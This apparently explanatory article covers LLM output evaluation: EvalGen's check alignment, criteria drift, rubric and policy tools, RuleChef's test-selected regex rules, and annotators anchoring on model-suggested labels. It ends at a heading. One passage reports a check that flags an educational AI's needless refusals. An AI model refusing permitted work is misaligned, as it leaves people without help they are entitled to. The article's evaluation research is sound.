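The alignment score is the harmonic mean of the share of bad outputs caught and the share of good outputs passed:

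alignment = 2 × caught × (1 − false failure rate) ÷ (caught + 1 − false failure rate)

For a set of checks on product descriptions, the two measures were 0.73 and 0.39. The score is therefore 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 ÷ (0.73 + 0.61), or 66.5%, where 0.61 is 1 − 0.39.

An alignment of 66.5% is only 16.5 percentage points better than chance. Tossing a coin for each output would catch half of the bad ones and fail half of the good ones, for an alignment of 50%.

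False failures also add up across checks. In the user study, EvalGen accepted a check only if it failed at most 20% of the good outputs. If four checks each failed 20% of the good outputs, independently of one another, together they would fail 59% of them. A developer who approves each check individually can therefore end up with a set that rejects most of the good outputs.

### The comparison with SPADE

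*SPADE* (2024), an earlier system by some of the same researchers, generates checks without asking people for input. It derives criteria from a prompt's revision history, then looks for the smallest set of checks that covers them while limiting how many good outputs are wrongly failed. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE on 100 product descriptions and 84 summaries of doctor-patient conversations, all written by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

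| | Products: EvalGen | Products: SPADE | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Bad outputs caught | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Good outputs wrongly failed | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Alignment | 66.5% | 54.4% | 48.3% | 48.3% |

On product descriptions, EvalGen caught about 36 of the 49 bad outputs and SPADE caught about 24. Each wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good ones. If a shop published only the descriptions that passed, 70% of them would be good with EvalGen's checks and 55% with SPADE's, compared with 51% without any checks. One of SPADE's checks searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed". EvalGen instead used a language model to judge whether the description stayed positive.

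On the medical test, the two sets of checks tied, although EvalGen's set was smaller. Both missed two thirds of the bad summaries, a poor result for a task in which including personal information was a common fault. Their alignment score was slightly below the 50% a coin flip would get, even though they failed bad outputs three times as often as good ones. The score heavily penalises a cautious set of checks for the bad outputs it misses.

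Two of the authors graded all 184 outputs in this comparison, with no independent reviewer, and the team also supplied EvalGen's criteria. They reported that some product descriptions contained bad reviews or were too long, and their criteria included a ban on negative reviews and a word limit. EvalGen therefore had help from people who knew what was wrong with the outputs, much as INTERVAL had an expert with the answer key. EvalGen used only 16 grades per task, while SPADE received all of them. But the two systems also select checks differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the human criteria alone contributed.

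### What nine practitioners did with the suggestions

For the user study, the team recruited nine people who had built products with language models. The participants had up to 40 minutes to write checks for a prompt that extracts up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from a tweet and describes each in a sentence.

Six of the nine participants asked for suggested criteria straight away, and a seventh wrote one criterion first. The other two started by grading between five and ten outputs. Participants then typically deleted some suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own, though one found that the suggestions already covered everything. Eight were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions matched what they wanted. The ninth noticed some that made no sense, such as a limit on response time, which a check cannot measure from the output text.

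Participants usually left the suggested type of check unchanged, even in the rare cases where it did not fit, such as using a language model to count words. They had clear views on which criteria suit code and which suit a language model, and they had a button to change the type. Inattention is therefore a likelier explanation than lack of knowledge or control, although the study is too small to establish this.

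Developers also deleted, without complaint, criteria for which EvalGen found no good check. This keeps bad checks out of the finished set, but it also leaves no record there of a standard the developer had wanted.

Participants looked at a table of all 100 results to see how the checks handled outputs they had not graded themselves. Only one participant went through it output by output, which can reveal bad outputs that every check has passed. The others went down each column looking for failures, so they were mostly checking for false alarms.

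The nine participants rated whether the checks aligned with their grades on a scale from 1 to 7, giving scores of 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. Some of the low ratings had a technical cause. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted the tool to ignore "Nike" if the tweet said "#Nike", while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same code, which looked for the character "#". This suited the second participant, but more grading could not help the first because every candidate check was based on the same interpretation of the criterion.

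Shankar and colleagues give a different main reason for the low ratings: participants were unsure of their own criteria while grading.

### Criteria drift

Two participants had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they failed any output that contained another kind of entity. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both decided to pass outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. This changed what the criterion meant, even though its wording could stay the same.

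Five of the nine reinterpreted a criterion in this way, and the same five wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call the problem a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading.

Old grades can then make EvalGen choose the wrong check. Suppose a developer grades ten outputs by the strict standard and marks four as bad, but three of these would be acceptable under the looser one. If the grades stay unchanged, a check for the old standard has an alignment of 100%. A check for the new standard catches only one of the four outputs marked as bad, so its alignment is 40%, and EvalGen keeps the check the developer no longer wants. People could go back and change their grades in EvalGen,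 and several did, but they had to remember which grades were out of date.

This is a serious problem for any design that asks for approval once, before the person has seen examples. A developer may read "the entities are proper nouns" carefully and approve it, but the approval covers only the cases the developer has thought of. The developer may soon disagree with the check built on that criterion, yet a log would still list it as approved, with the same wording.

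Labelling rules have the same weakness. A reviewer who accepts "contains 'http'" as a sign of spam may later decide that links to song lyrics are fine. That changes the reviewer's definition of spam, so the reviewer may need to revisit earlier decisions about other rules.

EvalGen made it awkward to add criteria while grading. Participants who thought of a new one had to wait for the candidate checks to finish running, move past the report card and start again. One said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Newer models would probably write better checks than GPT-4 did, but developers would still have to work out their own standards.

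### Learning, or being led?

Criteria drift may just be learning. Teachers revise their marking schemes when they see which mistakes students make, and Shankar and colleagues suggest that developers should likewise reassess outputs after changing a criterion. They also compare drift to the work of courts, where new cases keep testing existing standards. Participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw, and one said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." For this reason, the researchers doubt that the criteria would have settled in a longer study.

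But the change from "all" to "most" also brought the standard closer to what the model was already producing. The two participants may have realised that their first standard was too strict, or they may have got used to a fault in the output. Similarly, most participants saw GPT-4's list of suggested criteria before writing any themselves, so their approval could mean that they recognised their own standards in the list or that they adopted the model's. People can anchor on suggested labels, and they may do the same with criteria.

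Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, separated the two stages. They asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for a language model's answers. Participants first wrote criteria from the prompt alone for about 10 minutes per scenario, then read three outputs and revised their criteria for about 15 minutes.

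The study confirmed that people refine and add criteria after seeing outputs, and its examples fit both explanations. One dietitian used knowledge from outside the output to rule out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an output had recommended them. After another output began by stating that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to state right away whether a product was ideal. None of the dietitians had mentioned visual formatting at first, but after reading the outputs they wrote an average of 1.4 criteria about it.

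A dietitian may recognise a good layout in an output without having thought of it before, so adopting a feature from an output is not necessarily a mistake. But the criteria of experts, lay users and five language models became more alike after they had all seen the same outputs. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is genuine drift or closer to overfitting, in which a standard fits a few examples too closely. Their study cannot settle the question, because everyone within a subject saw the same outputs and no group revised its criteria without seeing any.

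Some apparent drift is just inconsistency. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could be chance. Individual ratings varied so much that only a change of more than about 4.4 points would be convincing evidence that one person had changed their mind. The importance researchers gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities stayed stable.

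Even so, unstable ratings made a program tuned to them look better than it was. The team tuned the program to the first round of ratings and used it to select new ideas. Its apparent improvement vanished after they corrected for the change in how people rated the repeated idea. For the same reason, a set of checks tuned to one session's grades could look better than it is.

Researchers could test whether people are learning what they want or being led by the outputs they happen to see by randomising those outputs. One group would grade outputs in which all the entities are proper nouns, and another would grade outputs in which only most of them are. If the groups ended with different standards, each would then grade the other's outputs. People who are learning what they want should move towards similar standards once they have seen the same range of cases. If each group kept the standard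 suggested by its first batch, the order of the outputs would be determining their standards. A third group could reconsider its criteria without seeing any outputs, and researchers could repeat a few outputs to measure how much of the change is noise. None of these studies took all of these steps.

### Moderation policies and rubrics since 2025

Criteria drift is likely in content moderation because the line between harsh criticism and abuse is hard to draw in advance. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes how platforms can give a written policy to a language model as its instructions. A moderator can then revise the policy in minutes, without retraining a classifier.

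In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2025) built a tool for such revisions. A language model writes comments that the current policy may handle badly. When the user marks a decision as wrong, the tool suggests two possible reasons, creates three similar comments to test the chosen reason, and proposes a change to the policy. The user can accept, edit or reject the change. The tool then runs the new policy on every comment collected so far and shows the old and new decisions side by side.

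Sixteen people with some background in AI wrote policies for a student forum and a restaurant review site, using this tool and a plain editor for up to ten minutes each. Afterwards they labelled 20 real comments for each site, and the researchers compared these labels with the decisions made under the participants' policies. Average F1 was 0.69 with the tool and 0.56 with the editor. Nine people included concrete examples in their policy with the tool, and two did with the editor. Participants said that seeing varied comments helped them set more detailed standards.

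This is good evidence that examples help people write down what they want. It is weaker evidence about drift, because participants labelled the comments only after they had finished revising. A policy that matches their final standards would score well even if they had picked up those standards from the tool's suggestions. Lee and Kahng did not count how many poor suggestions people accepted. One participant worried that some users "might give up on thinking for themselves".

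Lee and Kahng also tested the tool with simulated users, each following fixed rules about which comments to allow, so the simulation could not show standards drifting. Accuracy on real comments rose from 0.41 to 0.59 over seven rounds of revision.

People also revise rubrics, which list criteria and describe several levels of quality for each, as they use them. In Bai, Muller and colleagues' *iRULER* (2026), a language model comments on rubrics that people write and suggests improvements. Six people wrote a rubric, used it on a text and revised it until they were satisfied, which took 1.9 further rounds on average. One noticed that the criterion "organization" was also leading the model to correct grammar, and narrowed it to structure. Another found it exhausting to judge the rubric and the essay at the same time.

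In a separate experiment with 36 people, rubrics written with iRULER's feedback scored 86 out of 100, and those written with ordinary text feedback from a language model scored 78. A language model gave these scores, and the two human experts who checked its scoring looked only at essays, so it is uncertain whether people would find the iRULER rubrics better.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a team developing a chatbot. The team's experts made their criteria more descriptive during review, and disagreed with some of the automated judge's scores when they compared them with the chatbot's answers.

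People therefore kept revising their criteria in the newer studies, as they had with EvalGen. None of the studies measured whether a tool reduced drift, and it is not obvious that a tool should. A tool could make criteria more stable by helping people find gaps early, which would be useful, but it could also do so merely by discouraging revision.

### When a model drafts the criteria

A model's draft can save work without removing the need for review. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents that edit presentations, language models drafted the scoring rubrics and six experts revised them in two rounds. The developers say the drafts greatly sped up the work, but it still took about 150 hours. Reviewers had to imagine partly finished presentations and test whether the rubric scored them sensibly, which is much more demanding than reading the criteria.

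*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of machine drafts. Its system researches a subject on the web and writes a moderation policy, and in several areas its drafts were competitive with expert-written sections. The paper judged the policies by how accurately another model moderated content when given them. This test works well if the correct labels already exist, but it cannot show whether a platform's staff would still agree with those labels after reading difficult cases.

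Other results favour criteria written by people. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a test on 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved the accuracy of model judges by an average of 27%. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), expanding human criteria with a language model reduced agreement between automated and human judgements by 15% to 20%, whereas adding concrete examples improved it by 2% to 4%. A longer criterion may look more careful to a reviewer but shift the emphasis away from what its author meant.

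Agreement among judges is a weak test of such rewriting. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that model-clarified rubrics made model judges agree more with one another but no more with people. *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, offers some evidence in favor of the rewriting. Human reviewers who used a model-refined rubric agreed with one another substantially more than reviewers who used the original criteria in an earlier study, but the datasets differed in size, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

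A person's edit may also have little effect on the check. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 health conversations and left the answers unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 17% of cases with the model Gemma and 32% with LLaMA. With a judge like this, a reviewer could correct a criterion and still get much the same decisions as before.

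Revising a rubric can work when developers measure the result. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes checks on an educational AI system, including one for needless refusals. After the developers revised that check's rubric and replaced its single model judge with a panel, the share of benchmark answers it flagged fell from 10.8% to 0.2%. It still caught every example in a separate set of egregious failures. Because the developers made both changes together, the revised wording may explain only part of the improvement.

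### Keeping track of changing criteria

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, so that professional standards come first, but EvalGen's participants learned a lot from looking at outputs early. Experts can combine the two approaches by writing down their criteria, reading a varied set of examples and then revising the criteria, recording each change and the example that prompted it. Another expert could then judge whether a change corrects a fault in the criteria or merely accommodates a fault in the outputs. Szymanski and colleagues suggest a second review by experts where resources allow, but they have not tested their workflow in practice.

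Tools and guidance are beginning to include some of this. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a documentation template for language models used as judges, includes questions about whether the criteria changed after tuning and what made the developers stop. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) tests three candidate judges for each rubric against human labels, and withholds the automated score if none agrees well enough. EvalGen's report card is a weaker safeguard because it uses the same grades that selected the checks. With only three bad outputs among those grades, the measured share caught can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

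Separate test examples solve part of this problem, and RuleChef uses held-out texts to decide which rules to accept. But the labels on those texts reflect the standard people had in mind when they assigned them. If people have since changed their definition of spam or abuse, they need to relabel the affected texts before using them as a test.

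## RuleChef: a language model writes the rules and tests decide which stay

In HEIDL and RULER, a person decided whether to accept each suggested rule. In RuleChef, which Kovács and colleagues described in July 2026, a language model writes the rules and a test on labelled texts determines which ones stay. Nobody has to approve the rules, but people can comment on them, correct their output or delete them.

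The main experiment used decisions of the European Court of Human Rights from *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022). The task is to find passages that contain personal information and assign each to one of eight types, such as names, dates, quantities and codes (which include case numbers). A rule labels a passage instead of a whole text, but precision, recall and F1 work the same way.

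### From examples to a tested set of rules

The user describes the task and supplies labelled examples. RuleChef sets some of the examples aside as a development split for testing the rules (20% in the court experiment), and the language model writes the rules from the rest. All the rules in the experiments were regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. One matches "no." followed by a number such as 6210/73 and labels the number as a code.

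RuleChef first rejects any pattern that doesn't compile or that matches arbitrary text. It then runs the remaining rules and collects their failures. An early set of rules can produce thousands of failures, too many for one prompt, so the program groups them into missed passages, passages the rules should not have marked, and passages with the wrong type. The model receives the size of each group, a sample of up to 20 failures, and the current rules with their scores. It replies with a patch that can add, change or delete rules.

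The patched rules then run on the development split. According to the paper, the patch stays if F1 does not fall or if precision rises. The developers' documentation, KR Labs' *Learning & Refinement*, is slightly more lenient. It lets F1 fall by up to 0.5% and accepts any rise in precision, with no limit on how far recall may fall. A patch that raised precision from 80% to 81% and cut recall from 70% to 40% would therefore pass, although F1 would fall from 75% to 54%. The developers prefer precision because a wrong match does harm immediately, while a later rule can still find a missed passage.

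Kovács and colleagues also ran the process without the test:

| How the model wrote the rules | F1 for dates, codes and quantities | F1 for other types | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one attempt | 74.2 | 7.4 | 31 |
| With patches but no test | 63.2 | 38.2 | 38 |
| With patches and the test | 83.5 | 44.4 | 36 |

Without the test, patching made the rules for dates, codes and quantities worse than the first attempt, because the model wrote patterns that fitted little beyond the failures in its prompt. Each row is a single run, but the test's 20-point gain on these types is far larger than the variation of about 3 points between repeated runs.

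mySociety's *Using LLMs to write text classification rules* (2025) shows a similar gap in performance between old and new texts. The British charity had a language model write 1,500 regular expressions to sort parliamentary motions into eight categories and revised them until they worked on 1,000 training motions. On 1,000 other motions, the rules assigned 230 correct labels and 41 incorrect ones and missed 73, for a precision of 85% and a recall of 76%.

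The test can only select from the patches the model proposes. On 127 complete court decisions, RuleChef's 22 rules found 72% of the identifying passages, while a neural network trained on such decisions found 92%, with higher precision. If a court relied on the rules alone to anonymise its decisions, the other 28% of identifying passages would remain readable.

### Two right out of two

After the last round, RuleChef measures the precision of each rule separately on the development split. It uses these figures when two rules disagree about a passage: the rule with the higher assigned priority wins, and if the priorities are equal, the more precise one does. But a rule that was right on two matches out of two has a precision of 100%, and that is very little evidence. RuleChef therefore discounts precision with the Wilson lower bound, the lower end of a confidence interval that Edwin Wilson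 published in 1927:

lower bound = (p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured precision, n is the number of matches, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For a rule with two correct matches out of two, p is 1 and the formula simplifies to n ÷ (n + z²), which is 2 ÷ 5.84, or 0.34. For a rule with 95 correct matches out of 100, the formula gives (0.950 + 0.019 − 0.047) ÷ 1.038, or 0.89, so the second rule ranks higher despite its five errors.

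The discount changes the order of the rules that RuleChef learned from the court decisions:

| What the rule marks | Precision | Matches | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 100% | 2 | 0.34 |
| Places after "lives in" or "resides in" | 100% | 12 | 0.76 |
| Names after "Mr", "Mrs" and other titles | 93% | 69 | 0.84 |
| Single dates | 95% | 362 | 0.92 |

The discount did not remove the quantity rule, because it only affects which rule takes priority when rules conflict. On the test texts, the quantity rule also matched case numbers such as 1432/03, and F1 for quantities was 5.7. RuleChef has a final pass that tries leaving out each rule in turn and removes it if F1 does not fall. But on the development split, the quantity rule had two correct matches and no wrong ones, so leaving it out would probably have lowered F1.

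It is unclear why the split exposed none of the rule's errors, since another rule found about 20 case numbers there. Quantities make up only 2.7% of the passages in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, though, so a random split contains few of them. A developer could send every rule with a low bound to a person for review, which would have included this one.

### Where a person can intervene

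People influence RuleChef before the test by defining the task and labelling the examples. After the test, according to KR Labs' *Evaluation & Feedback*, a user can see what each rule matched and where it was wrong, delete a rule, correct an output, or comment on one rule or on the whole task. A correction becomes a high-priority training example, and a comment goes into the next prompt.

The prompt tells the model to act on comments even if the rules have made no errors. However, the patch still has to pass the test, and the documentation mentions no exception for patches that a person requested. Suppose a user comments that case numbers should no longer count as codes, but they are still labeled as codes in the development split. A patch that follows the comment will lower F1, and RuleChef will probably reject it. The user can delete the rule directly, but has to change the labels to change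 the standard for later patches.

An automated critic can send comments through the same channel. The critic is a language model told to act as a human domain expert, and it reads the rules, their scores and examples of their errors. According to KR Labs' *Coordinators*, its comments carry the tag "critic", so an organisation can separate them from human ones in its records. But the prompt for the next patch describes comments on rules as direct instructions from the user, so the model writing the patch may well give the critic's comments the same weight as a person's.

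This arrangement has advantages over having a reviewer approve rules one at a time. The test checks every match in the development split, whereas a reviewer may read four matches or none, and it checks the hundredth rule as thoroughly as the first. It also scores the rules as a set, so the score accounts for overlaps between them.

This method requires labelled data. In an earlier run by the developers, reported in KR Labs' *Benchmarks*, the model learned from only 25 labelled bank queries, but RuleChef used about 660 more to refine the rules. People had to label nearly 700 texts instead of reviewing the 108 resulting rules. That is worthwhile if the labels already exist, as they did here, but not if an expert has to produce them first.

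### Three sentences of feedback

Kovács and colleagues tested how well comments can repair rules. They read the rules from the court experiment and wrote one sentence about each of three faults. The quantity rule matched case numbers, the code rule missed case numbers that stood alone, and a rule for initials marked ordinary abbreviations as people's names. One round of patching took 92 seconds and two calls to the language model.

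| Type of passage | Comment? | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Yes | 5.7 | 35.6 |
| Codes | Yes | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| Names of people | Yes | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Dates | No | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Demographic details | No | 40.4 | 37.7 |

The comment on quantities told the model never to match two numbers separated by a slash, because those are case numbers. The gain of about 30 points is roughly ten times the variation between runs, but an F1 of 35.6 is still low. The comment would also wrongly exclude "3/4 of a hectare" if a decision mentioned it. The other two comments barely changed the scores.

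The 2.7-point fall for demographic details, such as nationality or profession, is also within the variation between runs, so another repair might not reproduce it. But regular expressions give the same result every time, which is why the score for dates did not change. The patch must therefore have caused the fall, although nobody had commented on demographic details. A user who repairs one rule needs to check the scores for the other types too.

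The experiment shows that a specific comment can quickly improve a very bad rule. It is weaker evidence about ordinary users, because the people who wrote the comments had built the system and knew how regular expressions go wrong. The experiment also didn't compare their comments with another automatic round or with comments from the critic, so some of the gain might not have needed a person. The paper does not report which texts the team looked at when choosing the three faults. If those texts included the test texts, the scores after the repair are too favourable.

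### Leaving the rest to the model

The team's second task was to sort bank customers' queries by what the customer wants, using part of a dataset called Banking77. RuleChef's 126 rules labeled 125 of the 200 test queries, 122 of them correctly, and left the other 75 unlabeled. This gave a precision of 97.6% but a recall of only 61%. Prompting the language model directly gave 98% for both.

RuleChef can pass the unmatched queries to a language model instead of leaving them unlabeled. Here, that would take 62.5% fewer calls than using the model for every query. Kovács and colleagues do not report the accuracy of this combination, but their figures imply that it would be between 96.5% and 98.5%. The model alone got four of the 200 queries wrong. If all four were among the 75 that the rules skipped, the combination would get 193 right, and if none were, it would get 197 right.

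Rules suit some categories much better than others. In the developers' earlier run, the rules found 95% of the queries about exchange rates but 22% of those about payees that the bank does not allow, because customers describe that problem in many ways. All 121 answers in that run were correct. The Wilson lower bound for 121 out of 121 is 0.97, which leaves room for a few errors, so the result did not justify KR Labs' conclusion that rules never give wrong answers. The run in the paper had three errors.

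RuleChef can also learn from a language model's answers instead of labels from people. After 50 answers, its rules covered about half of the bank queries with 96% precision. In this mode, the rules can repeat the model's mistakes, and a test against the model's own answers cannot reveal those mistakes.

### What a held-out test cannot catch

Labels from people contain mistakes too, so a patch can pass the test by reproducing a labelling error or fail by correcting one. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, looked for such errors with two automatic methods and flagged over 1,400 of the 10,003 training queries, or 14%. For example, "How long will it take for me to get my card?" has the label for card arrivals, but a query about how long a new card takes to come has the label for delivery estimates. The researchers had not yet checked the flagged labels by hand, so some may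 be correct. If 14% of the labels were wrong, a perfect rule would have a measured precision of about 86%.

With the court decisions, differences in annotators' judgement are a bigger problem than labelling errors. Annotators for *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* masked 67.9% of the passages on average, with a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points between annotators. So a rule's score on the benchmark can depend partly on who labelled the decisions in the split.

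A test also misses errors on kinds of text that the split does not contain. One rule from the developers' earlier run labels a query "card arrival" if "delivery", "received", "come" or a similar word appears anywhere before "card". The rules made no mistakes in that run, but this one would also match "When will my refund come through to my card?" None of the categories in the run concerned refunds, but a bank that used the rule on all its customers' queries would apply it to refund queries too.

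Sometimes a defensible rule is marked wrong because the category is vague. Many of the 41 incorrect labels in mySociety's test were on motions that mentioned the environment in a long list of subjects. The language model that produced the "correct" labels had not labelled the environment as a focus of those motions, but to the charity's staff the rules' answers "felt fair enough". Only the people who will use the labels can decide whether a passing mention should count.

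Categories can also contradict one another. *From Confusion to Clarity*, a September 2026 study, sorted products into a catalogue that had "Car Interior & Exterior" under one heading and "Car Interior" under another. Confusion between these two accounted for 114 of the system's 737 remaining errors, and inconsistencies of this kind accounted for 153 (20.8%). Someone reading the list of categories could spot the problem and merge the two, while better rules would not help much.

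### Rules approved by their own developers

The rules in *From Confusion to Clarity* are instructions to a language model. One rule for tablet cases assigns a product to mobile accessories if the listing names a specific tablet, such as an iPad, and to computers if it emphasises general materials such as leather. The paper's three authors reviewed a sample of 50 rules and accepted 87.3% on average, rejecting any they found incorrect, misleading, incomplete or unhelpful.

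Their approval shows that most of the rules looked sensible to people who understood the system well. But the authors had designed the process that wrote the rules and had an interest in its success. They also judged each rule next to misclassified products the model had derived it from, which was likely to make the rule look convincing.

Even at face value, the figure implies that about 58 of the catalogue's 455 rules were faulty, yet using all 455 raised the system's F1 from 74.2 to 76.7. The paper rightly points out that such a gain does not show that each rule is correct, which is why the authors read a sample. RuleChef, by contrast, measures every rule but does not require anyone to read them. An organisation could do both by having experts who did not build the system read the rules that pass the test, starting with those that have the lowest Wilson bounds.

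### Selection by weight

Learned weights can also select rules without human review. In *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes rules in plain English for tasks such as detecting fake reviews. The model then judges, for every training text, whether each rule points to one answer or the other, or does not apply. The system discards rules that apply to fewer than 20% of the texts. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, gives each remaining rule a weight that reflects how much it helps to predict the correct label alongside the others. A penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to exactly zero.

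When the task was to predict which headlines attract readers, a rule about surprising outcomes kept a positive weight, while one about urgency ended at zero. The zero weight means only that the urgency rule added nothing useful on these texts once the other rules were in place, not that the rule is false.

Combining the rules by weight was more accurate than having the language model combine them. Averaged over six tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2, the weighted rules were right 73.5% of the time. The model was right 70.8% of the time when given the same rules without the weights, and 68.6% when given the weights as well.

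RLIE needs a language model to apply each rule to a new text, so it is slower than RuleChef. It depends on its labels just as much as RuleChef does. If most of the fake reviews in the training data came from one website, a rule that described that site's style could get a high weight, and RLIE has no step where a person would see the rule and object.

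## The 2025 annotation experiment: what happens when people review suggested labels

RuleChef and RLIE choose rules by how well they fit labelled texts, so the chosen rules depend on how people produced the labels. Labelling from scratch is slow, and many teams now have a language model suggest labels for people to review. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the labels. They registered their hypotheses in advance and collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 people. Reviewers adopted most of the suggestions. The model that suggested the labels then scored far better against the reviewed labels than against labels people produced alone.

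### Five people per quote

The main texts were 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York in 2022, in which residents discussed the pandemic and their decisions about vaccination. Community workers had drawn up 20 themes, such as the influence of family and friends, or mistrust of the vaccine. A quote could have several themes or none. Five crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay, labelled each quote, and the researchers kept a theme for that quote if at least three chose it.

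Each crowdworker saw one version of the task. The control group got no suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's themes in a line of text below the quote, and a third saw the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI. The fourth group saw GPT-4's themes already highlighted in the form. Everyone could still choose other themes. The researchers also repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and with 200 quotes from conversations in Boston, for which there were 41 themes.

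### Overlap, speed and confidence

Schroeder and colleagues measured overlap as the share of GPT-4's suggested themes that the crowd also chose. The control group never saw the suggestions, so its overlap shows how often people and GPT-4 agreed independently.

| Who had to choose the theme | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 people | 40% | 81–87% |
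| At least 4 of 5 people | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 people | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Unanimous overlap was highest, at 38%, when the form highlighted the labels. Llama's suggestions had a weaker but still large effect, with 65% overlap at the usual threshold of three people.

People in the control group took 54 seconds per quote, compared with 66 seconds for people who saw highlighted labels and 78 for people who saw text suggestions. The researchers had expected suggestions to save time. But everyone who saw suggestions also had to rate their quality, which the control group did not have to do. This extra task could account for much of the 12-second gap for highlighted labels, so the study cannot establish whether the suggestions themselves sped people up or slowed them down.

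People who saw suggestions for the New York quotes felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task and the community better. The differences were small to medium. Since nobody knew the right answers, the study cannot show whether the extra confidence was justified.

### How a model can be scored against its own answers

GPT-4's average F1 over the 20 themes was 0.47 when the control group's majority labels served as the answer key. It rose to 0.79 when the key came from people who had read GPT-4's text suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the key came from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

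| Theme | GPT-4's F1, unassisted key | GPT-4's F1, assisted key |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Stress, fear and uncertainty | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Life after the pandemic | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The theme "basing decisions on data" shows how this happens. The control group gave it to only 4 of the 200 quotes. The reported F1 scores imply that GPT-4 suggested it for 18 quotes, including all 4 of these. (An appendix table appears to give 12, but then the second F1 score could not exceed 0.77.) Measured against the control group's labels, GPT-4's recall is 100%, but its precision is 22% (4 of 18).

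People who saw the suggestions gave the theme to 19 quotes, 15 of which GPT-4 had suggested. Against these labels, GPT-4's precision is 83% (15 of 18) and its recall is 79% (15 of 19). At least 11 of GPT-4's 14 apparent errors now count as correct, although the model did not change.

Scoring against the assisted key would also put a better model at a disadvantage. A new model that agreed perfectly with the control group, giving the theme to the same four quotes, would have an F1 of at most 0.35 against the assisted key, less than half of GPT-4's score. A team that used this key to choose between the two models would pick GPT-4, whose suggestions had influenced the key.

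Inflated labels can also mislead people who never look at the model's score. A health department that read the control group's labels would conclude that residents rarely mentioned data as a reason for their decision, whereas the assisted labels would suggest that they mentioned it about as often as the wish to get back to normal. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often errors in machine labels change a study's conclusions. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even with the best of these models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, most often because the analysis missed a real effect.

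Nobody had reviewed the labels in that study, so the figure does not apply directly to assisted labelling. But a review that leaves most suggestions in place will probably leave many of these errors too. Baumann and colleagues found a false positive rate of around 10% with 100 human labels alone, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers added machine labels to human ones without a statistical correction.

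### Why five reviewers are not five independent opinions

Teams often use agreement between annotators as a sign that labels are reliable. This makes sense if the annotators work independently, but annotators who see the same suggestion may agree because of it.

Suppose that half of all people would give a certain theme to a quote if they judged it alone. Now a model suggests the theme, and half of those who would have left it out accept it, so 75% of people choose it. The effect on a group of five is much larger than the effect on any one person:

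| | Without the suggestion | With the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| One person chooses the theme | 50% | 75% |
| Two people give the same answer | 50% | 63% |
| At least 3 of 5 choose the theme | 50% | 90% |
| All 5 choose the theme | 3% | 24% |

A majority vote cancels out mistakes that people make separately, but it amplifies an influence that pushes everyone in the same direction. It amplifies a suggestion's influence equally whether the suggestion is right or wrong. So the rise in overlap from 40% to more than 80% in the experiment does not mean that twice as many people chose the suggested themes.

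In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), Langner, Eliasz and colleagues had two annotators check a model's emotion labels for Polish texts with the labels in view. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the two annotators was 0.82 and 0.80, slightly higher than their agreement with each other, at 0.79. The team presents this as strong alignment with human judgement. That may be right, but two people who correct the same suggested labels will also tend to stay closer to those labels than to each other.

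### Was following the suggestions a mistake?

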